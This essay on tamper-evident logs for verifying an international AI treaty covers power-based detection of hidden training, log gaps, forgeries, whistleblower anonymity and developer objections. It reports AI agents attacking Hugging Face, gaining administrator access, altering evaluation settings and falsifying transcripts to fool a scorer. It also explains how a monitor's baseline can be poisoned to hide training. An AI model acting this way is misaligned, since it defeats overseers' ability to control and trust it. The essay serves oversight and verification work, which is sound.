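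AI agents create a similar gap if nobody keeps their transcripts. In a memo on 3 December 2026, the US attorney general told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its people instructed and what its AI did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, explains that the memo singles out zero data retention, where the model's supplier doesn't store prompts and answers. Prosecutors should ask whether that choice was reasonable given the risks, and whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems. The memo creates no new duty to keep records, so a treaty would have to impose one.

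The best countermeasure is probably to have the cluster's scheduler refuse any job above a certain size unless the log already holds a written approval with a person's name, the number of chips and the purpose. Managers could still give the real order by phone, and the approval could be vague or false. But inspectors would have a named person to interview, and any large job without an approval would be a violation in itself. This works only on clusters whose scheduler the inspectors can check.

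### Runs kept off the log

A developer could put harmless planning documents in the log and keep the real ones on a separate system. It could also train on chips that the treaty exempts, or in a data centre it never declared. Baker and colleagues divide the problem of undeclared computing into two tasks for inspectors, accounting for all use of known data centres and establishing that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

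A developer can leave a training run at a known site out of its log, but the run still uses electricity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether a sensor clamped to a chip's power supply could expose undeclared training. The sensor first recorded the current while the chip did its declared work of reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. A statistical model learned those patterns and then flagged anything unlike them, so it needed no examples of undeclared training.

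Kimpson disguised training in five ways, including alternating it with declared work, running both at once and lowering the chip's power limit. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained disguised training. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared answers, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

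Inspectors could use the developer's log of computing jobs as the declaration. If the log listed a chip as idle while its electric current suggested it was in use, they would know that an entry was false or missing. A network tap could also show traffic that no logged job explained.

The experiment used only one Nvidia H200 chip and a model of 168 million parameters, and the disguises weren't tailored to the detector. If inspectors monitored 10,000 chips separately at the same false-alarm rate, they would get about 1,100 false alarms an hour, though that rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. An alarm also doesn't show that the work was training, since undeclared computing unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation.

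The monitor can also fail without any sign of trouble if an operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the normal pattern, because the monitor may then treat training as normal. Adding 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches that set the alarm threshold completely hid the best-disguised run from Kimpson's monitor. The monitor still raised no alarm on declared work, so inspectors would have thought it was working. If inspectors instead forget to record one kind of declared work, the failure is usually obvious, because the monitor raises an alarm whenever the chip does that work. When idle time was left out of the recording, Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

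A data centre that inspectors don't know about would have none of these sensors. Inspectors would depend on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, with satellite images and public information as weaker supplements. Baker and colleagues note that states could collect intelligence without the other side's cooperation, but that third parties would find this intelligence harder to verify. A file leaked from a hidden site would almost certainly not match the log, because the site sends nothing to it. If a file that fails the match gives an address, a building plan or chip serial numbers, inspectors should follow up those details before calling it a forgery.

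### Finding documents missing from the log

Inspectors can't detect a missing memo from electricity use, so they need other ways to look for gaps in the documents. The simplest is to have each server number its entries and report a daily total along with the root hash. If numbers 5,001 to 5,400 are missing, the developer has to explain why. It also has to explain why a mail server that normally logs a million messages a day suddenly logs 600,000.

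A small, deliberate omission would be much harder to see. If the daily total normally varies by 1%, or 10,000 messages, nobody would notice 40 missing memos. And if administrators exempt an executive's mailbox from hashing, the server never numbers the messages in that mailbox, so the sequence has no gap.

Opening random entries in the log doesn't reveal missing records, because the developer chose what went into it. Inspectors have to start with records they found elsewhere and look for them in the log. Investigators used a similar method after AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. To test whether their data was complete, the investigators, from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research, picked 100 random messages from an unauthorised message board the agents had used. They then searched the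 agents' transcripts for the action that had written each one (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The results suggested that the agents in the data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset, so the investigators estimated that they held a bit over 90% of that activity. The agents had also communicated in places that the copy of the message board didn't include.

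At first, OpenAI gave the investigators only about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of an intrusion. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and the total rose to about 1,300. METR praised OpenAI's cooperation, so the episode doesn't suggest concealment. But even a helpful developer's first selection can leave out most of the relevant records, so inspectors need the right to ask for more.

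Treaty inspectors could do something similar in an office. They might pick 100 employees at random, choose a recent document from each person's computer, and check whether it was in the log. If all 100 were there, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such documents were missing. The employees shouldn't choose the documents themselves, because someone with a secret would pick a harmless one. The sample would also miss a forbidden project if its staff weren't on the list of employees or kept its documents on other computers.

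Inspectors could also use test records. Kimpson recommends checking that a power monitor flags known training, a test engineers call a positive control. When he tried this on a monitor whose threshold was set wrongly, it flagged only 0.17% of the training, while a working monitor flagged 100%. For a document log, a cooperating employee could write a test memo, and inspectors could check whether its hash appeared the next day.

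The test memo would have to resemble the documents a developer might want to hide. In Kimpson's test with the 18 added stretches, the monitor missed the disguised run but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so it would have passed an easier test that used only ordinary training. Similarly, a memo about the office car park could reach the log even if a filter removed every document that mentioned a secret project's code name.

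Interviews can reveal systems that inspectors didn't know to check. If several engineers separately describe a weekly planning memo and the log contains no such memo, the inspectors have found a gap. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to expose violations partly through inconsistencies, but they consider it unclear how well this would work, because it depends on how well accomplices can lie. Suppose each of 50 people on a secret project had a 5% chance of revealing it when interviewed. Interviewing ten of them would expose the project 40% of the time, and interviewing all 50 would expose it 92% of the time. This calculation assumes that their answers are independent, which real people's wouldn't be, and a developer could make the chances much lower by coaching its staff.

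### Hashes that come late or outlive their records

A developer can commit to a record on time and then lose it. If an insider has a copy of the record and its salt, inspectors can still check that copy against the commitment. Otherwise, they know only that a record is missing.

Copyright lawsuits have already involved disputes over what AI developers deleted. In one, authors and newspapers sought OpenAI's messages with its lawyers about deleting pirated data. The judge said the messages might be privileged but that it was "not a good look" for the company to have changed its position, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that The New York Times and other publishers have separately accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs.

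Random challenges would reveal widespread losses. If a developer had lost 1% of its originals, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of the missing ones. But if it had destroyed 40 chosen memos out of a million records, the same 300 challenges would be nearly useless, with only a 1.2% chance of hitting one. If a leak pointed to a particular day, searching that day's entries in the auditing room would show which originals were missing.

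A treaty could also require a backup that the developer can't quietly erase. The developer could encrypt a copy of every record and store it on disks in a room that neither side can enter alone. A million records a day, at 100 kilobytes each, would fill about 36 terabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Security is the harder problem, since one room would hold most of the company's secrets. The backup would also need a way to delete personal data when the law requires it.

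Late hashing would also let a developer log a harmless version of a document that had already leaked. If the treaty allowed 30 days to log a document and the engineer's summary leaked on the tenth day, the developer would still have time to replace it.

A late entry that matches an incriminating leak is still good evidence, because a developer would hardly log a forgery against itself on purpose. But a late entry proves little if it contradicts the leak, because by then the developer knew what it needed to contradict. The treaty would need to allow some late entries because servers fail, but the developer should report each failure the day it happens and mark the affected entries as late when it adds them.

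### False records committed on time

A developer that plans to break the rules might log five summaries of the same run, with totals ranging from half to twice the treaty limit, then open whichever one helps it most in a dispute. Because the hashes are salted and unlabelled, inspectors can't see that the five entries describe one run. The treaty could prevent this by giving each run a number and reserving one place in the Merkle tree for its final summary, much as each place on the North Korean map has one leaf. Drafts could go elsewhere in the log, but the developer couldn't later present a draft as the final version.

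An insider could plant a false record too. Suppose an employee who wants to damage the company, or who works for a rival state, saves a forged summary of a run in a shared folder in March. The document server hashes it that night along with everything else. When the employee leaks it in September, its hash matches the log, and the developer seems to be lying when it truthfully says the run never happened.

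Planting requires access and months of patience, so few forgers could manage it. But the possibility weakens every match, especially when coverage is low. If *f* is the share of forgeries that somebody planted in time, and the odds were even before the check, a file that matches is genuine with probability

*c* / (*c* + *f*).

If *f* is 5%, a matching file has a 95% chance of being genuine when coverage is 95%, but only a 67% chance when coverage is 10%. When a log has large gaps, both a match and the lack of one are therefore weak evidence of whether a file is genuine.

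The best defence against a planted file is to look for other traces of the same event. A real training run on 4,000 chips would leave a scheduler entry, a month of high power use, and messages between people waiting for the results, while a planted summary would probably have none of these. The server's commitments can also cover which account saved each file and which accounts later opened it. If only the leaker ever opened the summary, inspectors should be suspicious. The developer could also send employees a nightly list of everything logged under their names, so they would notice a document they hadn't written.

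AI agents can falsify records without human help. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, where agents had made it appear they had taken one action when they had taken another. The falsifications it found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning suggested they wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people. METR couldn't rule out subtler cases, and its automated search had missed some falsified transcripts that METR later found by other means.

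A hash log would have helped with only part of this. The investigators thought agents probably hadn't edited or deleted old messages on the board, but they couldn't rule it out, because OpenAI copied the board after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. If an outsider had held hourly root hashes of the board, the investigators could have checked whether the earlier messages had changed. The false transcript entries were already false when the system recorded them, so a log would have preserved them unchanged.

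A log can also misrepresent who chose a test's settings. OpenAI says five agents ran commands on its own research computers on 19 July and changed evaluation settings, in an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). If an agent changes a safety test's settings before the test starts, the log will record the altered settings as though staff had chosen them. Inspectors could detect this only by comparing the settings with a separate record of what a person had approved. A later change would be detectable from the log because the settings would no longer match the hash.

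Developers' own monitoring may not fill these gaps. In its October 2026 review, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR found weaknesses in the system OpenAI had used to monitor its internal agents, including training runs it did not yet cover. This is another reason for someone other than the developer to keep the second record of an agent's actions.

Inspectors would also need to be careful when using AI models to read the records. The transcripts from the Hugging Face incident were so long that the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. It made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators saw no specific case of it lying but weren't confident that they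 would have detected one. Inspectors who used a developer's own model to search that developer's log would face the same risk, so they should give the same records to models from different suppliers and have people read the entries that an accusation depends on.

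## Would the log protect or expose the person who leaks?

The log could do either, depending largely on whether inspectors can check a leaked file without the developer's help. If they can, nobody has to vouch for a file that matches a committed hash, so the leaker can stay anonymous. But if inspectors have to ask the developer to open an entry, the developer learns which document leaked and can look up who read it.

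### Leaks that need no witness

Without a log, the recipient of a leaked document may have to show it to its owner to find out whether it is real. In May 2017 the news site The Intercept received a top-secret US intelligence report by post from a sender it didn't know. Garrick (2017), an FBI agent, described what followed in *Criminal Complaint*. On 30 May the outlet gave a copy to the agency that had written the report. The agency confirmed that the report was genuine and noticed creases, which suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out by hand. The agency found from its records that six people had printed the report. One of them, Reality Winner, had been in email contact with the outlet from her desk computer. She admitted the leak to Garrick on 3 June.

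The Intercept (2020) wrote that verifying the document was "fraught with risk" and that its process had been flawed. But it denied that its errors had got Winner caught, and quoted The Washington Post's view that her own mistakes would probably have done so anyway. If the agency had lodged hashes in advance, and each file had contained its salt, the outlet could have authenticated the report without handing over a copy. The agency could still have checked its printing records once the story appeared. Treaty inspectors face less of this risk than a newspaper because they don't have to publish.

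An insider might not need to remove a document. If the developer's document store displayed each file's entry number in the log, the engineer could memorise the number of the training summary and pass it to inspectors, who would demand that the developer open that entry. She would then have no copy on her laptop for anyone to find. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree to protect whistleblowers' tips about what to investigate, but not digital transfers of models, data or code. An entry number would probably be protected as a tip. However, inspectors can't check a number by themselves, so they would have to ask the developer about one particular document.

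### From 400 people to six

Public logs for website certificates have the same problem. In the usual check, the user gives the server an entry and the server returns an inclusion proof (*Think Global, Act Local*, 2020). The server can easily tell which entry the proof is for, and therefore which website the user wants to visit (*Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data*, 2019).

Suppose inspectors ask for a proof for the engineer's summary. Of the developer's 5,000 employees, 400 can open the folder that contains it, and six of those have opened the file.

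| What the developer knows | Possible sources | Chance of naming the leaker at random |
|---|---|---|
| Someone leaked something | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| The leak came from this folder | 400 | 0.25% |
| The leak was this summary | 6 | 17% |
| Only two of the six downloaded it | 2 | 50% |

The calculation assumes that the leaker opened the file under her own account. If a colleague sent it to her in a chat, she may not be among the six, and the developer could punish an innocent person. The leaked copy might also contain hidden marks specific to one reader.

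Developers can already use access records to search for leakers without a tamper-evident log. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* describes how OpenAI's security team investigates leaks, based on a report by The Information, a technology news site. The team gives the text of a news story to a model that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The model finds files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with this method. A treaty log would add to the leaker's risk mainly by making access records more complete and harder to dispute.

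Tamper-evident access records can also protect employees. A manager who wanted to blame a critic for a leak couldn't secretly add the critic's name in September to records that the developer had committed to in March. Inspectors also need these records to spot planted forgeries.

The developer could encrypt the access records so that inspectors could read them but most of its staff could not. *VAMS* (2018), a design for logging requests for confidential data, encrypts the private contents of each request for the user and the auditors. It also prevents other parties from linking the requests to each other. But a developer's server has to detect each access to record it, so the developer could secretly keep an unencrypted copy.

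### Hiding the real question

Inspectors could ask for 100 entries at once, 99 of them decoys chosen at random. If six people had opened each document, and no one had opened more than one, the developer would have 600 possible sources to consider instead of six.

This works only if the developer can't tell which question is real. A guilty developer probably can, because it knows which of the 100 documents describes a forbidden run. A batch of 100 records chosen at random from a log of a million would include that document only once in 10,000 tries. If the developer had thought there was a 1% chance that inspectors were acting on a leak of that document, seeing it in the batch should raise its estimate to 99%.

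Decoys also become less effective with each leak. If each batch points to 600 of the 5,000 employees, about nine people besides the leaker would match all three of the first three batches by chance. After a fourth, about one other person would remain.

A fixed schedule protects the leaker better. If the developer has to show inspectors every training summary each quarter, they can check a leaked one without making an unusual request, although the developer gives up more secrecy. If inspectors searched a whole day's records in the auditing room, the developer would learn only which day they searched, which would do little to identify the leaker if most employees opened something that day.

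The leaker is safest if the leaked file contains its salt and the inspectors have their own copy of every commitment, because they can then check the file without the developer learning of it. If the treaty left the list of commitments with the developer, inspectors could use private information retrieval, though giving them the list is simpler. *SoK of Used Cryptography in Blockchain* (2019) describes this technique as a way to get an answer from a server without revealing the question to it, but it requires considerable processing. The design in *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* splits each request between two servers, neither of which receives the other's share. A developer that controlled both servers could defeat it.

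Even a silent check protects the leaker only until inspectors act on the result. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, so a developer that faces one may guess that somebody talked. Routine random checks of chips would hide the leak better. If a forbidden run used 4,000 of a developer's 10,000 chips for a month, two in five random checks of chip activity that month would find a chip used in the run, so a check prompted by the leak would not stand out.

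### Signing as an unnamed employee

If a leaked file matches nothing in the log, or an insider can only describe what she saw, inspectors would at least want to know that the source works for the developer. *Crypto-Book* (Maheswaran, Jackowitz and colleagues, 2014) presents a way to prove this without giving a name. The leaker chooses a list of colleagues and signs the document with her own secret key and their public keys. Anyone can verify that someone on the list signed it, but can't tell who.

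A ring signature shows that someone in a group of colleagues signed, without revealing which one. The colleagues don't have to cooperate or even know about it. A group signature also hides the signer among a set of people, but somebody has to set up the group first. In many designs that person can identify the signer, so a treaty shouldn't give the developer that role.

Most people don't have signing keys, so Crypto-Book creates a key pair for each social-media account and splits the secret key among several servers. A thief would have to break into all of them to steal it. Requesting a key could reveal a leaker, so the servers send invitations to everyone on a list she supplies anonymously. A treaty could make this step unnecessary by requiring that every employee get a key on joining the company.

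Maheswaran and colleagues built a version for whistleblowers, Crypto-Drop, on top of SecureDrop, an open-source system for sending documents to journalists. With 100 people on the list, signing took 0.56 seconds, checking took 0.38 seconds and the signature was 5.6 kilobytes. All three grow roughly in proportion to the list, so listing all 400 people with access to the folder would make the signature about 22 kilobytes. Users took an average of 66.5 seconds to submit a signed document, compared with 17.5 seconds for an unsigned one.

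A signature that any of 400 people could have made does little to protect the leaker if the developer knows that only six people opened the file. It also shows only that an employee signed the document, which could still be a forgery. A matching hash is better evidence that a document is genuine, so these signatures would be most useful for testimony and for files that the log missed.

Crypto-Drop's signatures are linkable, meaning that the recipient can tell whether the same person made two of them. This stops one employee from posing as three witnesses, but it also lets anyone who later obtains her secret key test whether it produced an old signature. A developer that seized her laptop might be able to confirm its suspicions that way. Ring signatures based on RSA keys don't have this weakness, but they don't show whether several tips came from the same person.

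### An office that everyone visits

Baker and colleagues propose a procedure that doesn't require insiders to take anything out of the company. They doubt that encrypted messages or the anonymity network Tor would be enough, because an employee may be under video surveillance or using a compromised computer. Instead, the inspectors would secure a building near the developer's offices, and employees would visit it in person.

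1. The developer loads its declarations, such as its training code, onto a personal computer.
2. It periodically sends a range of relevant employees to the building, whether or not they have anything to report. Every visit lasts the same time, so a long conversation doesn't give anyone away.
3. Each employee reads the declarations about their own work. A representative of each side supervises, but neither can see the screen or keyboard.
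4. The employee can privately tell the inspectors that a declaration is wrong.
5. The inspectors take away only a hash of the declarations, which they compare with what the developer has declared elsewhere.

The room layout lets the inspectors know that the employee has read the declarations, and lets the developer know that the inspectors have not. The developer's representative can't see the screen either, which makes the employee harder to intimidate. The hash stops the developer from showing its staff an accurate declaration while giving the inspectors a false one. If the developer had already committed to its declarations in a log, the inspectors could also check that it hadn't rewritten them for the visit.

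Employees don't have to know that they have seen a violation. The engineer might notice only that the declared total for her run is half what she remembers. She wouldn't need a copy of the summary, and the inspectors wouldn't need to ask the developer to open it. But if the inspectors immediately challenged a declaration that only six people had read, the developer would again have six suspects.

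The procedure fails if everyone who knows the truth is willing to lie. A small, loyal team could confirm a false declaration about its forbidden run. The hash would match because the developer had told the same lie everywhere, and the other employees would find nothing wrong with the declarations about their own work.

A developer could also send impostors or leave out the people who know most. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors check publication records and social media, test whether visitors have the knowledge their jobs require, and compare each team's size with what is normal. Any honest member of the group could also report the deception.

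The size of a company's workforce is another limit. At half an hour each, 400 employees would occupy one room for five 40-hour weeks. At the chipmaker TSMC or Amazon's cloud business, which each have around 100,000 employees, it would take 24 years. Baker and colleagues would therefore invite mainly the most relevant staff at large companies, which risks missing someone who knows about a violation.

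### Legal protection and the dismissals at OpenAI

Since secrecy can fail, the draft treaty also protects whistleblowers whose names become known. It covers employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who, in good faith, give the treaty body or a member state credible information about violations, such as hidden chips or false declarations. It also covers family members and close associates who help them or are at risk. Governments would have to prevent dismissal, blacklisting, lawsuits, imprisonment and other retaliation, and confidentiality agreements could not block a protected disclosure. Whistleblowers and their families would get asylum or humanitarian protection, travel documents, and help with safe transit.

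The treaty body could reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, and unauthorised disclosure would violate the treaty. But a developer that worked out the name from its own access records might not break that rule. The ban on retaliation would still apply, although the developer could dismiss the whistleblower and give another reason. The treaty could forbid developers from searching access records for a source, but inspectors would find this hard to enforce.

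A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge why an employer fired someone. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on OpenAI's side of it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI also said it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

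The researchers reject this account. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking information about less monitorable model designs to The Information. They said they believed all their outside contacts were within their job mandates, and that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

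Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and IT didn't remove it when she asked. The letter says that the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox, and that she accidentally opened a sensitive one and told the executive within minutes.

The draft treaty might not have protected the three even if it had been in force. It covers disclosures to the treaty body or a member state, and METR is neither, so employees who work with outside evaluators would need separate protection.

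A tamper-evident log could have shown when Wang opened the email, when she reported it and whether she had already asked IT to remove her access, but not whether she opened it by accident. It could also have shown what Korbak sent to METR. To judge whether he was allowed to send it, an outsider would need the rules in force that day, and the researchers say OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. If a developer committed a hash of each version of its disclosure policy, it couldn't later claim that a new rule was already in force when an old message was sent.

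## Why might developers resist, and what could they gain?

A developer would face most of the drawbacks of a tamper-evident log from the first day and see most of the benefits only later, when somebody circulated a forgery or doubted a safety claim. AI developers don't appear to have taken a public position on such logs, but their conduct in 2026 gives some indirect evidence of what they would object to.

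### Secrets in the timing and number of entries

Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that companies fear rivals will learn the core insights behind their competitive advantage. Anthropic appears to take this risk seriously. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it gave the evaluators extensive internal data on how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR added that some of them were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

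A list of salted hashes contains no readable text, but it shows how many records a developer makes and when. If the cluster's scheduler normally adds 200 entries a day and one Monday adds 5,000, a rival could infer that a large training run has begun. A surge of entries from the testing software might reveal that a new model is nearly ready for release.

The developer can hide these patterns by sending one unlabelled batch at the same hour every day, always with the same number of entries. If it makes about a million real records a day, it could pad each batch to two million entries with commitments to the word "empty". The batches would take 64 megabytes a day, or 23 gigabytes a year. Because the commitments are binding, the developer couldn't later open the commitment to a real memo as "empty". Cankaya takes similar precautions with network taps. His taps send no timestamps, because the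 last digits could carry a hidden message, and a gateway run by the developer forwards the hashes in batches or at random times.

However, padding makes missing records harder to notice because the daily total never falls. Inspectors would have to check the real totals in the isolated auditing room.

Developers may also object to some kinds of record much more than others. The earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. The later assessment drew on much more research data, which probably explains the difference. If so, a developer might readily log its safety reports and approvals for training runs while strongly resisting logging its research notes.

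### A new target for spies

The commitments would be almost useless to a thief without the salts. A thief could do more harm with the material that inspectors need to settle disputes, which includes the original records, the salts and any sealed backup. A spy who got into one room might find years of email, research plans and test results. Cankaya therefore requires that the equipment be at least as secure as the data centre it monitors, and that it protect the data from both the owner and the inspectors.

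Existing technology can provide some of the protection developers would need to let others check their private data. Harack describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which code that the parties could inspect ran on private data from several organisations without exposing it. He thinks confidential computing, a chip feature that shields data while a program uses it, is probably good enough for commercial AI work, but he wouldn't rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. For the most sensitive data, he suggests a neutral data centre overseen by both sides, where computers would use earlier commitments to check that the developer had supplied the true records.

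Storing less is a simpler defence. Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce the risk of keeping training data and customers' prompts for verification. They had audits of computation in mind, so the five may not all suit leaked files.

| Way to reduce the risk | Effect on checking a leaked file |
|---|---|
| Exempt customers with little data | None, if the leaked file is one of the developer's own documents |
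| Let customers keep their own records | Inspectors may need the customer to produce the original |
| Delete records after a short time, perhaps days | A copy that contains its salt can still be checked, but inspectors can't search for a near match |
| Encrypt the records in a guarded building, or keep them in the data owner's country | None, if inspectors can still use the auditing room |
| Keep only a small random sample | With a 1% sample, the original will be missing 99 times in 100 |

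If the developer stores each document's salt with the document, it can keep the hashes permanently and delete the originals on its normal schedule. Spies would then find little beyond what they could already steal from the company's mail server.

### Lawsuits that reach preserved records

A company that keeps records for one purpose may have to produce them for another. OpenAI faced this risk in the copyright suits brought by The New York Times, other publishers and authors. On 13 May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had asked for the deletion or privacy law might have required it. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its promises to users.

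The duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the plaintiffs could still seek logs OpenAI held. In November Wang ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026. According to OpenAI, the preservation order did not affect business customers with zero-data-retention agreements, whose prompts and answers it didn't store.

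A developer's lawyers would probably conclude that it is safest not to keep records. A treaty that required developers to keep five years of internal email would also preserve it as evidence for competitors, shareholders and former employees who sued. Even the hashes could help a plaintiff authenticate a leaked memo or show that a record had existed and was now gone.

The best reply is to limit what the treaty makes a developer keep and who can use those records. National laws could bar other litigants from using records that exist only because of the treaty, although they couldn't reasonably protect ordinary business records that a court could have obtained anyway. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial precedent, since it exempts companies' confidential information from freedom-of-information requests. The log could also help a developer defend itself. If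 it recorded each routine deletion on the day it happened, the developer could show that it had followed its normal schedule and had not destroyed a file after learning of a lawsuit.

### When a court can compel an opening

A commitment makes it easier for a court to demand the original record, because the court can check that it received the right one. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (Cohen, Scheffler and Varia, 2022) examines this under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which stops the government from forcing people to give testimony that incriminates them. Handing over a document can count as testimony because it implies that the document exists, that the person has it and that it is the one the government asked for. In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to compel this if those facts were a "foregone conclusion" and the government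 wasn't relying on the person's honesty.

Cohen and colleagues turn this doctrine into a test that the government has to pass before it can compel an act:

1. It must show from evidence that the person is able to do what it asks.
2. It must specify a way to check the result that doesn't depend on the person's word.

For the engineer's training summary, the order would require the developer to produce a salt and a record that together hash to the value the inspectors received in March. The signed receipt would help show that the developer once had both. Anyone could check the answer, and a false record would fail the check because the commitment is binding. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the government can generally compel people to open commitments this way.

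They reach the opposite conclusion about making a commitment. A commitment hides its content, so a court that ordered someone to commit to a particular memo couldn't tell from the result whether the person had used that memo. Under a treaty, a court could therefore enforce the opening of a logged record much more easily than honest logging.

The framework is a proposal, and American courts disagree about similar cases. Massachusetts's highest court has held that the government can compel a person to enter a password to decrypt a drive, while Indiana's has held that it can't. A developer would have less protection than an individual, because the Supreme Court has held since *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that companies can't claim the Fifth Amendment privilege. The test would matter more for an executive who kept incriminating records and salts on a personal device.

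A court also can't compel someone to produce a record that no longer exists, or rely on a commitment that its maker could open to show either of two different records. Cohen and colleagues discuss a similar problem with deniable encryption, which shows harmless files if the user enters a "duress" password. Under their test, the government could make a suspect enter a password but couldn't dictate which one unless it had a way to tell the results apart. A treaty should therefore specify the commitment method, so that no developer can choose one with a secret way to change the content later.

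Unless national law gave treaty inspectors some of a court's powers, they would have to rely on the treaty's own penalties for refusing to open an entry.

### Deletion duties and zero-retention promises

European privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances, but a tamper-evident log is designed to prevent anyone from removing an entry without detection. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that storing data for verification might conflict with data-protection rules and with what customers want. They note that prominent AI companies offer zero-data-retention options.

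A developer can resolve much of this conflict by deleting the record and its salt but keeping the commitment. If the salt was long and random, nobody can then use the commitment to test guesses about the person. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data protection authority, CNIL, accepted a similar approach, in which a company erases the data needed to check a commitment. An unsalted hash would be much harder to defend, because anyone who has it could still test guesses against it.

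A leaked copy that contained its salt would still match the logged hash. If a person asked a developer to erase a complaint about their health, the log could still authenticate a stolen copy. The developer could prevent this by leaving such records out of the log.

Customers' conversations could mostly stay out too, because a dispute over a forbidden training run depends on the developer's own plans, approvals and test results. If a treaty needed records of customers' use, the developer could hash each exchange, give the salt to the customer and keep no readable copy. The customer would then hold the record, as Baker and colleagues suggest for larger organisations. The developer would keep its promise not to retain content, but a customer that had helped to break the rules could delete the evidence.

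### Losing the power to deny a true leak

The log would stop a developer from calling a genuine document a forgery, and this is the objection the developer is least likely to raise in public. Cankaya's model of cheating shows what being able to make that false denial could be worth. He assumes that a cheat wants to stay hidden, and that the risk deters it when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain.

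Suppose a forbidden training run is worth $1 billion to a developer and exposure would cost it $5 billion. If the developer can dismiss leaks as forgeries, the chance of exposure might be 10%. The expected penalty is then $500 million, and cheating is profitable. If hashes committed in advance raise the chance to 30%, the expected penalty is $1.5 billion, and cheating is no longer profitable. The developer loses the chance to profit from cheating, but the treaty is meant to prevent that, so the loss isn't a reason for inspectors to give way.

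Honest developers could reasonably object that a genuine message can be a joke, an angry exaggeration or one side of an argument, and that a matching hash would make it harder to explain away. Staff who knew that any message could be authenticated might switch to phone calls, which would leave the company with worse records of its own decisions and inspectors with less to check.

The developer could reduce this problem by logging approvals, compute allocations, test results and formal reports, but not casual chat. This would also protect employees who never chose to make their messages provable, the same concern behind the privacy case for deniable email. However, the log then couldn't authenticate a chat in which a manager ordered staff to break the rules.

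### The cost of storage, hardware and staff

Baker and colleagues estimate that storing customers' usage data would add around 0.01% or less to the cost of processing it. Their rough calculation spreads the price of a $90 two-terabyte drive over a year and stores each byte for a month, which comes to $3.75 × 10⁻¹² a byte. Processing a byte with a 70-billion-parameter model, on a chip that rents for $2 an hour, costs about $1.96 × 10⁻⁸. On these figures storage adds about 0.02%, or about 0.23% if the developer keeps each byte for a year. The calculation leaves out backups, guards and staff.

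Monitoring hardware would cost more. Cankaya expects that governments and companies will accept a system only if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of what the monitored hardware costs. These figures are targets rather than measured costs. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, these limits would be $300 million and $30 million.

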